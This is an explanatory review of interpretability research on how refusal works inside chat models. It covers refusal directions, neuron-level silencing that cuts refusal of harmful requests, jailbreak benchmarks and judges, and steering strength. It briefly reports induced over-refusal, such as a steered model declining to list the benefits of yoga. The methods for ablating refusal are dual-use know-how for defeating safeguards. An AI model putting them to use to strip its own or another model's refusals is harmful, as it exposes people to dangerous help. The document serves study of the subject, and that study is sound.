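# Refusal as a late-layer gate: how instruction fine-tuning gives a small set of neurons control over whether a language model refuses

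## What refusal is inside a model, and how researchers test what controls it

Refusal is when a language model declines a request instead of answering it, usually with a stock opening such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Chat assistants refuse requests for help with fraud, malware or violence because their developers trained them to. That training starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and produces an instruct model (also called a chat model), which follows instructions and refuses some of them. The two models have the same architecture and most of the same knowledge, but they respond very differently to harmful requests. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) tested both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, on the same 100 harmful requests. The base model refused 4% of them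 and the instruct model refused 89%.

Something inside the network changed between those two figures. Identifying that change requires understanding the network's parts and what experiments on them can prove.

### Layers, the residual stream and neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the prompt, the network holds a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Google's small Gemma 2B has 18 layers, and Meta's Llama-3 70B has 80. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own but which every layer reads from and adds to. Whatever one layer adds stays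 there unless a later layer cancels it.

Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the vector at each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer ℓ in a form equivalent to this:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

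After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A refusal therefore begins with a high probability on a token such as "I" right after the user's request.

An MLP block contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron has an activation, a number that depends on the prompt, and an output vector, which stays fixed once training ends. Apart from a constant term in some designs, the block's output is the sum of these products:

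MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here a is a neuron's activation and w is what *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) calls its output vector. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that the same formula holds for the gated MLPs in the Llama family, where only the calculation of a is more complicated. A neuron with activation zero adds nothing to the stream, and doubling its activation doubles what it adds. An experimenter can therefore turn a single neuron's activation down or up while the model runs and see how this affects the text.

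Single neurons can be hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that many respond to several concepts with no obvious connection, so researchers have often looked for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole residual stream, and many neurons and attention heads can contribute to it at once. The two descriptions are compatible, because a neuron's direct contribution along a direction u of length one is a(w · u), its activation times the overlap between its output vector and u.

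### What the two stages of training change

Pretraining produces the base model by adjusting a network's parameters to predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text. That objective doesn't require the model to answer questions, so a base model may well follow a question with another question, as a web page might.

Fine-tuning then continues the training on much less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the network learns to predict good responses written by people or other models, including polite refusals of harmful requests. Developers often follow this with preference fine-tuning, in which the network learns from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this by first training a second model to score responses, then training the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization skips the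 scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other.

Much of the network's organisation survives fine-tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared where base and instruct models store facts. The researchers ran a model on a true statement and on a false one that differed only in its subject. They then copied the internal state at one layer and token from the first run into the second, and measured how far the model's output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token mapped where the relevant knowledge sits. For Llama-3.1-8B, the base and instruct maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The two models were more alike in where they stored facts than in how they represented them. States copied from the base model nearly always worked in the instruct model, but copying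 in the other direction often failed, so fine-tuning had added new ways of representing the facts. Unlike the map of facts, the direction associated with refusal differed between the two models.

### Discrimination, necessity and sufficiency

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that is far more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Calling it a refusal neuron combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

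Discrimination means that internal activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts, whether or not the difference affects behaviour. Researchers can establish it through observation alone. Necessity means that the model stops refusing when the activity is removed. Researchers test this with ablation, which removes a component's contribution during a run. Sufficiency means that adding the activity makes the model refuse something it would otherwise have answered. Researchers test this with steering, which changes internal activations while the model runs.

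An invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose a model has three neurons, A, B and C. On harmful prompts, A's activation averages 6, and B's and C's average 4 each. On harmless prompts, A averages 1, and B and C are at 0. A's output vector affects only the topic of the text. B and C add their activations to a refusal score, and the model refuses whenever the score exceeds a threshold.

| Prompt and intervention | Refusal score (B + C) | If the threshold is 2 | If the threshold is 6 |
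|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, none | 8 | refuses | refuses |
| Harmful, A set to 0 | 8 | refuses | refuses |
| Harmful, B set to 0 | 4 | refuses | answers |
| Harmless, none | 0 | answers | answers |
| Harmless, B raised to 4 | 4 | refuses | answers |

Neuron A discriminates best, with a gap of 5 against 4 for the others, but has no influence on refusal. With a threshold of 2, B is sufficient but not necessary, because C can produce refusal without it. With a threshold of 6, B is necessary but not sufficient. The activations on unaltered prompts are identical in both versions of the model, so observing those activations can't distinguish the two.

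Real networks also show this gap between containing information and using it. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) examined how models infer a task from examples in the prompt. A probe (a simple classifier trained on internal activations) identified the task with 100% accuracy, but changing the activations at any single position never transferred the task to a new prompt.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as a worked example of which conclusions an experiment supports. If a layer's activations predict refusal, they argue, a researcher can conclude only that refusal is decodable from that layer, because something in an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusal. If intervening on a component changes the refusal rate, the researcher can draw the stronger conclusion that the intervention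 affects refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that the component is the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold on other kinds of prompt. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the method had established.

Another weakness of interventions is that setting an activation to zero, or adding a large vector, can put the network into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing across many prompts and comparing with controls. Removing components and restoring them can also identify different parts of the same mechanism. In a small example in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), disrupting components one at a time identifies three as necessary, while restoring them one at a time finds only one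 that is sufficient by itself.

A refusal gate is a component whose state decides whether the model refuses. Discrimination is weak evidence for a gate, because a component that only carries information related to refusal can also discriminate. Ablation and steering together are much stronger evidence, though they don't rule out another gate elsewhere in the network.

### One direction in thirteen chat models

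*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied both tests and set the framework for later work. It studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Developers had aligned six of them (the Qwen and Yi models) by fine-tuning on examples and the other seven (Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) by preference optimization.

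The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. For a given layer and token position, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = x̄(harmful) − x̄(harmless)

Up to this point the result is pure discrimination. Every layer and position yields some such vector, and most have no special claim to control anything. Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidates by their effects on a separate validation set: erasing the vector had to suppress refusal, adding it had to cause refusal, and erasing it had to leave responses to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. To erase it they scaled r to length one, giving u = r/‖r‖, and applied a projection:

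x′ = x − (u · x)u

The number u · x measures how much of the direction is present in x. Subtracting that much of u from x removes the component along u and leaves the rest of x unchanged. The researchers did this at every layer and every token. For the opposite test, they added r to the stream only at the layer r came from.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Erasing the direction cut refusal sharply and produced responses that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. Adding the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests made them refuse those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

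Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, and the two experiments support this on the prompts they tested. Joshi and colleagues would call the direction a control handle, and hold that strict necessity concerns what would have happened on a particular prompt. This objection is weaker for a network than for a patient in a drug trial, because researchers can run the same network on the same prompt with and without the direction. Uniqueness is harder to establish because, as Barez and colleagues point out, finding one direction that steers refusal does not rule out other structures that also matter.

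It is also unclear what the direction represents. Models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so the difference between the average activations for the two groups mixes the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger, and they present the work as an existence proof. The method has nonetheless become standard. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses it with 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts.

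The experiment also provides little evidence about where in the network refusal happens. The researchers erased the vector at every layer, so the result cannot show which layer matters. Their search also could not have found a late mechanism, because they excluded candidate vectors from the last fifth of the layers. A vector from those layers may only encode the word "I" or "As", and erasing it would block the usual opening words of a refusal without affecting whatever caused the model to refuse.

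### How researchers count refusals

All of these results depend on counting refusals, and the counting method can change the answer. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) supplies the prompts. It pairs each of 100 harmful requests, spread across ten categories, with a benign request on the same topic. Of the harmful requests, 55 are new and the rest come from earlier collections. The benign requests are used to identify models that refuse too much, and Llama-2 refused more than 60% of them. With only 100 prompts, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

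*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three ways to detect refusals: searching for stock phrases, running a classifier trained to detect them, and using another language model as a judge. Phrase matching takes the least computation. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of 12 phrases, such as "I apologize" or "I am unable to". They also used Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, because the two scores can differ. One altered model's response to a request to prove that the Earth is flat was an explanation that it is round, which contained none of the phrases and was not harmful. Another model's response began with "I cannot" but then provided help.

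Phrase lists can also mistake ordinary courtesy for refusal. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and then offers advice. Heavy interventions can also produce degenerate text that a keyword classifier counts as refusal, as Herring and colleagues found in two strongly steered Qwen models.

Chao and colleagues tested six automatic judges of whether a jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's safeguards) had succeeded, comparing them with the majority verdict of three human experts on 300 prompts and responses. A phrase-matching rule agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, Llama Guard 2 87.7%, and Llama-3-70B with a suitable prompt 90.7%. These figures don't directly measure how well each judge detects refusal, because a response can fail to help an attacker without refusing. On the narrower question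 of whether a model has refused a harmless request, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which phrase matching came close to the judgments of three human annotators.

Model judges handle the nuances better, but someone still has to decide what counts as a refusal. For example, a reply might stay on the topic of a harmful request but leave out everything usable. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) classes such a reply as a refusal under its written criteria. The reply would probably rank as a soft or partial refusal on the five-step severity scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), and a phrase list would miss it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested six evaluators against human labels and concluded that the choice of evaluator is an important source of variation in published results.

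Phrase matching is especially likely to distort comparisons between base and instruct models. Fine-tuning teaches models to use stock refusal phrases, so a base model that refuses in other words can appear never to refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* scored Gemma models on harmless prompts using both phrase matching and the safety model LlamaGuard-3. Phrase matching generally found more refusals than LlamaGuard-3 in the fine-tuned versions, but fewer in the base model (0.4% versus 3.2%).

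## Silencing and amplifying 0.1% of neurons in eight instruct models

Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal with a direction that spans the whole residual stream, and their search left out the last fifth of the layers. Herring and colleagues instead searched every layer for individual MLP neurons. Their method, contrastive neuron attribution (CNA), finds the neurons whose average activation differs most between two sets of prompts, then multiplies those neurons' activations by a chosen number while the model writes its reply. They tried it on eight instruct models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

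### How the method selects neurons

CNA needs two short lists of prompts. For refusal, Herring and colleagues used eight harmful requests and eight harmless ones. Many of the harmless prompts keep the wording of a harmful one but change the subject, so that a question about picking a lock has a counterpart about baking a cake. The researchers ran the model on each prompt and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token, where the model is about to begin its reply. For each neuron j, they then took the difference between the two averages:

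δⱼ = āⱼ(harmful) − āⱼ(harmless)

Arditi and colleagues compute their refusal direction with the same subtraction, applied to the residual stream instead of neurons. Pairing the prompts doesn't affect the result, because the average of the eight differences equals the difference between the two averages.

Herring and colleagues then ranked the neurons by the absolute size of δ and kept the top 0.1%. They left out neurons that fire on every kind of prompt, since these have no special connection to harmful requests and changing them could disrupt any text. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons in each, so the numbers for that model are:

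32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons in total

0.1% of 458,752 ≈ 459 neurons selected

If the selected neurons were spread evenly, each layer would have about 14 of them. The search takes 16 runs of the model and needs no gradients or extra training.

The ranking uses the absolute value of δ, so it can also select neurons that are more active on harmless prompts. A neuron that averages 0.2 on harmful prompts and 3.2 on harmless ones has a δ of −3.0, so it ranks above a neuron that averages 2.5 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. In Llama and Qwen models, activations can also be negative, so a negative δ may come from a neuron that is near zero on harmless prompts and strongly negative on harmful ones. It would therefore be wrong to assume that all 459 neurons push the model towards refusal.

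The ranking also compares neurons on their raw scales, so a neuron whose activation varies widely for unrelated reasons can rank above a less variable one that separates the two lists more reliably. With only eight prompts in each list, chance affects the ranking too. If a neuron's activation has standard deviation s within each list, the standard error of δ is √(s²/8 + s²/8), or half of s. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by dividing each neuron's difference by its spread before ranking.

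CNA ranks neurons using only their activations and ignores their output vectors, so despite its name, it doesn't estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output. In the previous section's invented example, it would rank neuron A first, even though that neuron has no influence on refusal. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared several ways of choosing neurons and found that methods that estimate contributions were far better than raw activation at identifying which neurons a model could do without.

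Once CNA has a list, it replaces each selected activation a with m × a, where m is the multiplier. The change this makes to an MLP block's output is:

change = (m − 1) × (sum of aⱼwⱼ over the selected neurons in that block)

At m = 1 nothing changes, and at m = 0 the selected neurons add nothing to the residual stream. The size of the change depends on the prompt because it scales with the neurons' activations. If the selected neurons are nearly inactive on a request for a cake recipe, silencing them barely alters the recipe. Steering with a fixed vector adds the same amount whatever the prompt. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation, since the same addition can have different results depending on how inclined the model already was to refuse.

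### Refusal rates at m = 0

Herring and colleagues gave each model the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, first unaltered and then with the selected neurons silenced. Refusals became less common in all eight models, but by very different amounts. These three results show the range:

| Instruct model | Refusal rate at m = 1 | Refusal rate at m = 0 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 2% | 98% |
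| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | 18% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 58% | 36% |

Silencing the neurons cut refusal by less than half in two of the eight models, including Qwen2.5-3B, so the paper's conclusion that refusal fell by over 50% across all tested architectures isn't true of every model. The unaltered refusal rates also differ between the paper's tables, so it's only safe to compare a silenced model with the baseline from the same table.

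Even the smallest of these three effects, a fall of 32 percentage points, is too large to be sampling noise. Qwen2.5-7B almost stopped refusing when about a thousandth of its MLP neurons were silenced. This is strong evidence that those neurons are necessary for its refusals, at least as the researchers counted them. Qwen2.5-3B still refused most of the requests, so other parts of that model can produce a refusal without the selected neurons. Those parts might be similar neurons just below the 0.1% cut-off, or other components such as attention heads. The refusal rate alone doesn't show which.

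Zero may also be an unusual value for a selected neuron on both harmful and harmless prompts. Feng and colleagues avoid this by setting each neuron to its average on the comparison text. They also repeat their experiment on randomly chosen neurons, matched in number and layer. Herring and colleagues report no such control, so their results don't show how far refusal would fall if they silenced some other 0.1% of neurons in the same layers.

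### What the models wrote instead of refusing

A lower refusal rate could mean that the model now does what the user asks, or just that it has stopped using the phrases by which researchers recognise a refusal. The difference matters especially here because many of the selected neurons are close to the output, where they could directly affect the choice of words such as "I" and "cannot".

Herring and colleagues counted refusals with a keyword classifier. Estimates of how well such classifiers work vary widely. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with human annotators on 90% of 401 responses to XSTest, a set of prompts for measuring excessive refusal. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals that people had identified, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. In *Beyond a Single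 Direction* (2026), phrase matching caught only 36% of the refusals on a set of 50 harmful instructions.

These errors wouldn't matter much if they were equally common before and after an intervention, but silencing late neurons could easily make them more common. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 requests, all with stock phrases, and after the intervention still refuses 60, half with stock phrases and half in other words. A keyword classifier would report a fall of 60 points, from 90% to 30%, when the true fall is 30 points.

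A second measurement in the study gives some idea of what the new responses contained. Herring and colleagues scored them with StrongREJECT, a rubric that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed to measure how useful a response would be to someone with a harmful aim. In its original form, a language model judges whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. The two ratings run from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is:

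score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal always scores 0, as does a response that doesn't refuse but offers nothing specific or convincing. Souly and colleagues compared the rubric with the judgments of five human labellers on 1,361 responses to jailbreak prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rubric's average error was 0.077, compared with 0.580 for a search for refusal phrases, which gave full marks to many responses that the labellers considered useless. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap, with an average success rate of 68.3% by keyword matching and 26.8% by a judge that followed the StrongREJECT criteria.

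In the Llama models, silencing the selected neurons raised the StrongREJECT score by only 6% on average. Since the score can't exceed 1, that is a rise of at most 0.06. Yet Llama-3.1-70B refused 68 fewer requests per 100. If each of those 68 refusals had become a moderately useful answer, scoring 0.5, the model's average score would have risen by 0.34.

The increase may be small for several reasons. Some responses may still have been refusals, worded in ways that a language model judge would recognise but a keyword classifier would miss. Others may have addressed the topic vaguely or harmlessly. The intervention could also have made the models less able to give detailed answers, as Souly and colleagues found with many jailbreak prompts. The benchmark results below suggest that the models kept their general knowledge, but picking an option in a multiple-choice test is much easier than writing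 detailed instructions.

The keyword results show that the selected neurons strongly influence whether a model produces a recognisable refusal. The StrongREJECT results are much weaker evidence that the same neurons control whether a Llama model will help with a harmful request. Neurons could influence the refusal without controlling whether the model helps if they expressed a decision that the model had made in earlier layers.

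### Comparison with steering the residual stream

Herring and colleagues developed CNA as an alternative to contrastive activation addition (CAA), a widely used way of steering through the residual stream. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced CAA with pairs of multiple-choice prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows a certain behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The average difference between the residual streams at that letter gives a steering vector v. During generation, the researchers add a multiple of it to the stream at one layer:

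x′ = x + αv

A positive α encourages the behaviour and a negative α discourages it. α isn't comparable to CNA's multiplier m, because CAA leaves the model unchanged at α = 0 and CNA does so at m = 1, and no value of α corresponds exactly to silencing a set of neurons.

Herring and colleagues ran both methods at a range of strengths and measured text quality by how often the output repeated the same sequences of words. Strong CAA made the output degenerate into repetition or nonsense, but silencing neurons with CNA did not. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Strong CAA reduced the scores almost to zero, while *Model Neuroscience*, an article by Nous Research, the company behind the study, reports that CNA left them unchanged at every strength.

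Guessing would get about a quarter of MMLU's four-option questions right, so a score near zero probably means the steered models had stopped giving valid answers. The score is better evidence that their output had collapsed than that they had lost knowledge.

Panickssery and colleagues found much less damage in their own tests of CAA. On a two-option version of MMLU, the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the correct answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.59 with the refusal vector added and 0.64 with it subtracted. But they kept the multipliers small because they had found that larger ones made the text worse. So both groups saw CAA damage a model when it was strong enough, and Herring and colleagues' results at high strengths come from a setting that the inventors of CAA recommend avoiding.

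A more informative comparison would use a suitable layer for CAA in each model, adjust both methods until they reduced refusal by the same amount, and then compare the damage. Raj (2026) tuned CAA with similar care in *How Far Can You Steer?*, which covers four instruct models and seven behaviours. He chose a layer for each behaviour, then the strongest useful setting that kept losses on three benchmarks within a fixed limit. The best layers were 12 to 16 out of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B and 17 to 19 out of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B. With a limit of three percentage points, 40 of 55 chosen settings still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit on new questions.

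Careful tuning didn't remove all of CAA's problems. When Raj steered Llama-3.1-8B away from refusal and let it write freely, at least one response failed to end within 4,096 tokens for 7 of the 24 prompts. Other research supports Herring and colleagues' general complaint about steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of changing a model's behaviour, not including CNA, on two Gemma models. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect, and no activation-steering method was more effective than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage.

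The keyword classifier counted collapsed text from two Qwen models as refusals, which makes the comparison even harder. Their refusal rates under strong CAA may make the method look worse at suppressing refusal than it was, but producing nonsense isn't a success for CAA either, so collapsed responses need a separate category.

The evidence that CNA does no damage has gaps too. A repetition score detects repetitive text, but a fluent answer to the wrong question would still score perfectly. Yang and colleagues guard against this by having a language model rate fluency, relevance and the intended effect separately, with a zero on any of them making the overall score zero. A stable MMLU score doesn't rule out damage either. At settings that Raj had chosen to protect MMLU and two other benchmarks, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10 percentage points.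 These results are for CAA, not CNA, and most of the individual falls were within the margin of error because each test had only 64 questions. Still, they show that a model can keep its score on multiple-choice questions while getting worse at tasks that require several written steps.

### Amplification on a single prompt

Testing whether the selected neurons are sufficient for refusal requires amplifying them, and Herring and colleagues report only one example of this, using a prompt about lock picking. At m = 2, Llama-3.2-1B refused more firmly, while Qwen2.5-3B produced repetitive text. Lock picking also appears among the eight harmful prompts the researchers used to select the neurons, so this is hardly an independent test.

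Herring and colleagues give no refusal rates for any multiplier above 1. Such rates would be of limited use for harmful requests, because a model that already refuses 90% of them has little room to refuse more. Testing harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues did for their refusal direction, would be far more informative, but the paper doesn't report whether amplification makes a model refuse them.

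Multiplying activations may also be a poor way to test whether these neurons can cause refusal. Suppose a selected neuron averages 4 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless ones. At m = 2, its activation on a harmless prompt rises to 1, a quarter of its usual level on a harmful one. Reaching 4 would take a multiplier of 8, which would push the same neuron to 32 on a harmful prompt. A neuron at exactly zero would stay there at any multiplier. So even if a model kept answering harmless requests at m = 2, the neurons might still be able to cause refusal. A better test would set each neuron to its average on harmful prompts while the model reads a harmless one.

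Accounts also differ on whether amplification degrades the model's text. Herring and colleagues describe the text in their summary as fluent at all steering strengths, but Nous Research lists as a limitation that amplifying the selected neurons still degrades quality, and leaves open why silencing them doesn't. The repetition in Qwen2.5-3B fits Nous Research's account. An unchanged MMLU score is compatible with both, since a model can choose the right letter and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph.

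### Where the selected neurons are

Herring and colleagues describe the neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts as concentrated in the final 10% of layers, which is the basis for calling the refusal gate late. In Llama-3.1-8B, that would be about three layers, 29 to 31 counting from zero. But Nous Research's interactive plot of 200 neurons with the largest differences in that model covers 15 different layers between 11 and 31, starting about a third of the way through the network. The range doesn't show how many neurons are in each layer, and most may well be near the end, but at least some of the neurons that CNA ranks highest are in the middle of the model.

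The paper includes fuller counts for two smaller instruct models, again based on the top 200 neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, 87% of these neurons are in the last three of 16 layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, 58% are in the last three of 36 layers, and 95% are in the last quarter. "The last quarter" is therefore a safer description than "the final 10%", at least for these two models.

Some of the confusion may come from a mistake about the number of layers in the models. Herring and colleagues list Llama-3.1-8B as having 16 layers and Qwen2.5-7B as having 36, whereas Raj gives the correct figures of 32 and 28. An earlier version of the plot, Nous Research's *Refusal Circuit*, gave its 200 neurons as 0.087% of the model's total, which would be right for a network with 16 layers of 14,336 neurons; the current version has the correct figure of 0.044%. The error doesn't affect the refusal rates, but it would affect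 any claim about a fraction of the network's depth.

The concentration in late layers also does not appear to be specific to refusal. Herring and colleagues used the same method to find neurons that respond to two unrelated contrasts, one about capital cities and one about subject-verb agreement. In Llama-3.2-1B, the last three layers contained 86.5% of the top 200 neurons for capitals and 82.5% for verb agreement, almost the same as for refusal. This could be because late layers turn all kinds of information into words. The ranking method could also be partly responsible. Panickssery and colleagues note that values in the residual stream generally grow very quickly from layer to layer. If neuron activations also grow with depth, ranking neurons by raw difference will favour late layers whatever the topic.

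## How strong an intervention must be, and when it breaks the model

Nous Research left open why doubling the selected neurons can spoil a model's text when silencing them doesn't.

The claim that CNA keeps text fluent at every strength applies only to silencing. Herring and colleagues define strength as 1 − m and ran their repetition and MMLU tests from strength 0 (m = 1) to strength 1 (m = 0), so none of those tests amplified anything. Beyond the lock-picking example, they say only that an extreme multiplier can overwhelm the residual stream.

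### Equal and opposite changes

It would be natural to assume that doubling the neurons changes the model more than silencing them does. At a single layer, it doesn't, because the change is m − 1 times the selected neurons' total contribution c:

m = 0: change = −c

m = 2: change = +c

If c has length 10, silencing and doubling both move the stream by 10, but in opposite directions. The size of the move alone therefore can't explain why only one of them damages the text.

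For small changes, theory also predicts equal damage. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed what happens when a researcher adds a vector αv inside a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. They measured damage by cross-entropy, which is higher the less probability a model gives to the tokens that actually come next. Near α = 0 they proved that:

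rise in cross-entropy ≈ kα²

The constant k is never negative, and it grows as v more strongly favours some likely tokens over others. Because α is squared, steering by −α raises cross-entropy as much as steering by +α. In experiments on language models, cross-entropy rose on both sides of α = 0 in the predicted U shape.

The theory covers adding a fixed vector, not applying a multiplier, and the approximation fails as the strength α grows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that at very large strengths, the model's output stops depending on the prompt. This happens because the model normalises the residual stream before its final step, which discards the stream's length and keeps its direction. When the added vector is huge, only that vector's direction remains.

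Between these extremes, stronger steering can weaken the intended effect. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), expression of most personality traits rose at low strengths, peaked and then declined, while coherence fell throughout.

### Possible reasons for the asymmetry

Herring and colleagues don't test any explanation for the asymmetry, so the following are hypotheses based on how the intervention works.

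Amplification may compound across layers. Suppose a selected neuron normally adds 4 units to the stream, and a second selected neuron, in a later layer, adds 1 unit plus 0.75 for every unit the first one added. The second neuron then also adds 4, for a total of 8. At m = 0 both add nothing, so the total falls by 8. At m = 2 the first neuron adds 8, which raises the second neuron's activation to 7. The multiplier doubles that to 14, so the total is 22, a rise of 14. Silencing can't compound in this way, because a neuron multiplied by zero adds nothing whatever happens in earlier layers. If the second neuron instead became less active in response to the first, that drop would partly offset the effect of doubling. Amplifying one layer at a time would test this hypothesis.

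Amplification may also do more damage than silencing because it produces more unusual activations. Many of the selected neurons may be nearly inactive on harmless prompts, so silencing them would give them values that the rest of the network often receives. Doubling a neuron's typical activation on harmful prompts could push it beyond any value that occurred in training. Researchers could test this by recording the highest activation each neuron reaches on ordinary text and checking whether the damage begins above that level.

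Networks may also compensate better for a missing contribution than for an excessive one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews research on this self-repair. In one well-studied circuit that predicts which name completes a sentence, backup attention heads take over when researchers remove the main ones, and heads that normally oppose the main ones have less effect. Compensation for the refusal neurons can't be complete, since refusal fell sharply without them. The opposing heads complicate this explanation, because similar components might oppose the refusal neurons more strongly when those neurons are amplified.

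There is better evidence that starting and stopping a refusal are different kinds of change, even when the text stays intact. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with two possible answers. They asked for the answer in one version of each prompt and told the model to withhold it in the other. They then copied internal states between the two runs. In the best layers, copying the final token's state from the answering run into the refusing run produced the correct answer every time. The reverse copy never produced a refusal. Copying the states at the last three tokens produced refusals in 84% of cases.

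Adding the average difference between the two states as a vector stopped the model from giving answers at a strength of 0.5, but it took a strength of 2 to make the model refuse explicitly 84% of the time. At strengths in between, the model often neither answered nor explicitly refused. These refusals came from an instruction, not from safety training, although a similar asymmetry appeared in a smaller test with harmful prompts.

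### Measuring a dose against the residual stream

A multiplier of 2 may be a slight change in one model and an enormous one in another, depending on how much the neurons contribute. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, proposes a common scale, using the simplest case of a single neuron. The intervention adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector v to the residual stream r:

r′ = r + tv

The number t is the dose. Liu compares it to the dose of a drug, which does nothing if it is too small and is toxic if it is too large. To make doses comparable between neurons, Liu defines a coherence budget B, the dose at which the addition is as long as the stream itself, and expresses the dose as a fraction g of that budget:

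B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

g = t / B

The fraction g is a single-neuron version of a ratio that *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, 2026) uses to compare the signal from an MLP block with the signal that bypasses it.

Later layers also normalise the stream before reading it, so what matters to them is how far the dose turns the stream towards v. Liu measures this by the alignment, the cosine of the angle between r′ and v. (It has nothing to do with alignment in the sense of AI safety.) An alignment of 0 means that the two are at right angles, and 1 means that they point the same way. A neuron's output vector is usually almost at right angles to the stream, so r and tv form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, which gives:

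alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

For example, if the stream has length 60 and v has length 1.5, the budget is 40. A dose of 20 gives g = 0.5 and an alignment of 0.45. Doses of 40 and 400 give alignments of 0.71 and 0.995. Measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places. This confirms that v is at a right angle to the stream, but the rest of the formula is trigonometry, so the match is not evidence about the models' behaviour.

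Behaviour enters through two thresholds. The trigger is the alignment at which the behaviour changes, and the ceiling is the alignment at which the output collapses. Liu's control-window rule is that a neuron can control a behaviour coherently only if:

trigger < ceiling

Liu acknowledges that this rule is close to a definition, because a neuron can't control a behaviour coherently if the text collapses first. The rule becomes informative if researchers can predict the thresholds before they intervene.

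To find how high the dose can go before a model breaks, Liu increased it for 24 randomly chosen neurons in each model until the text degenerated. The dose needed to reduce refusal is less clearly defined because refusal declines gradually as the dose rises, so Liu uses the dose at which the intervention has half its full effect.

| Event | g | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal reaches half its full change | about 0.50 | 0.45 |
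| Llama-3.1-8B collapses | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B collapses | 0.31 | 0.30 |

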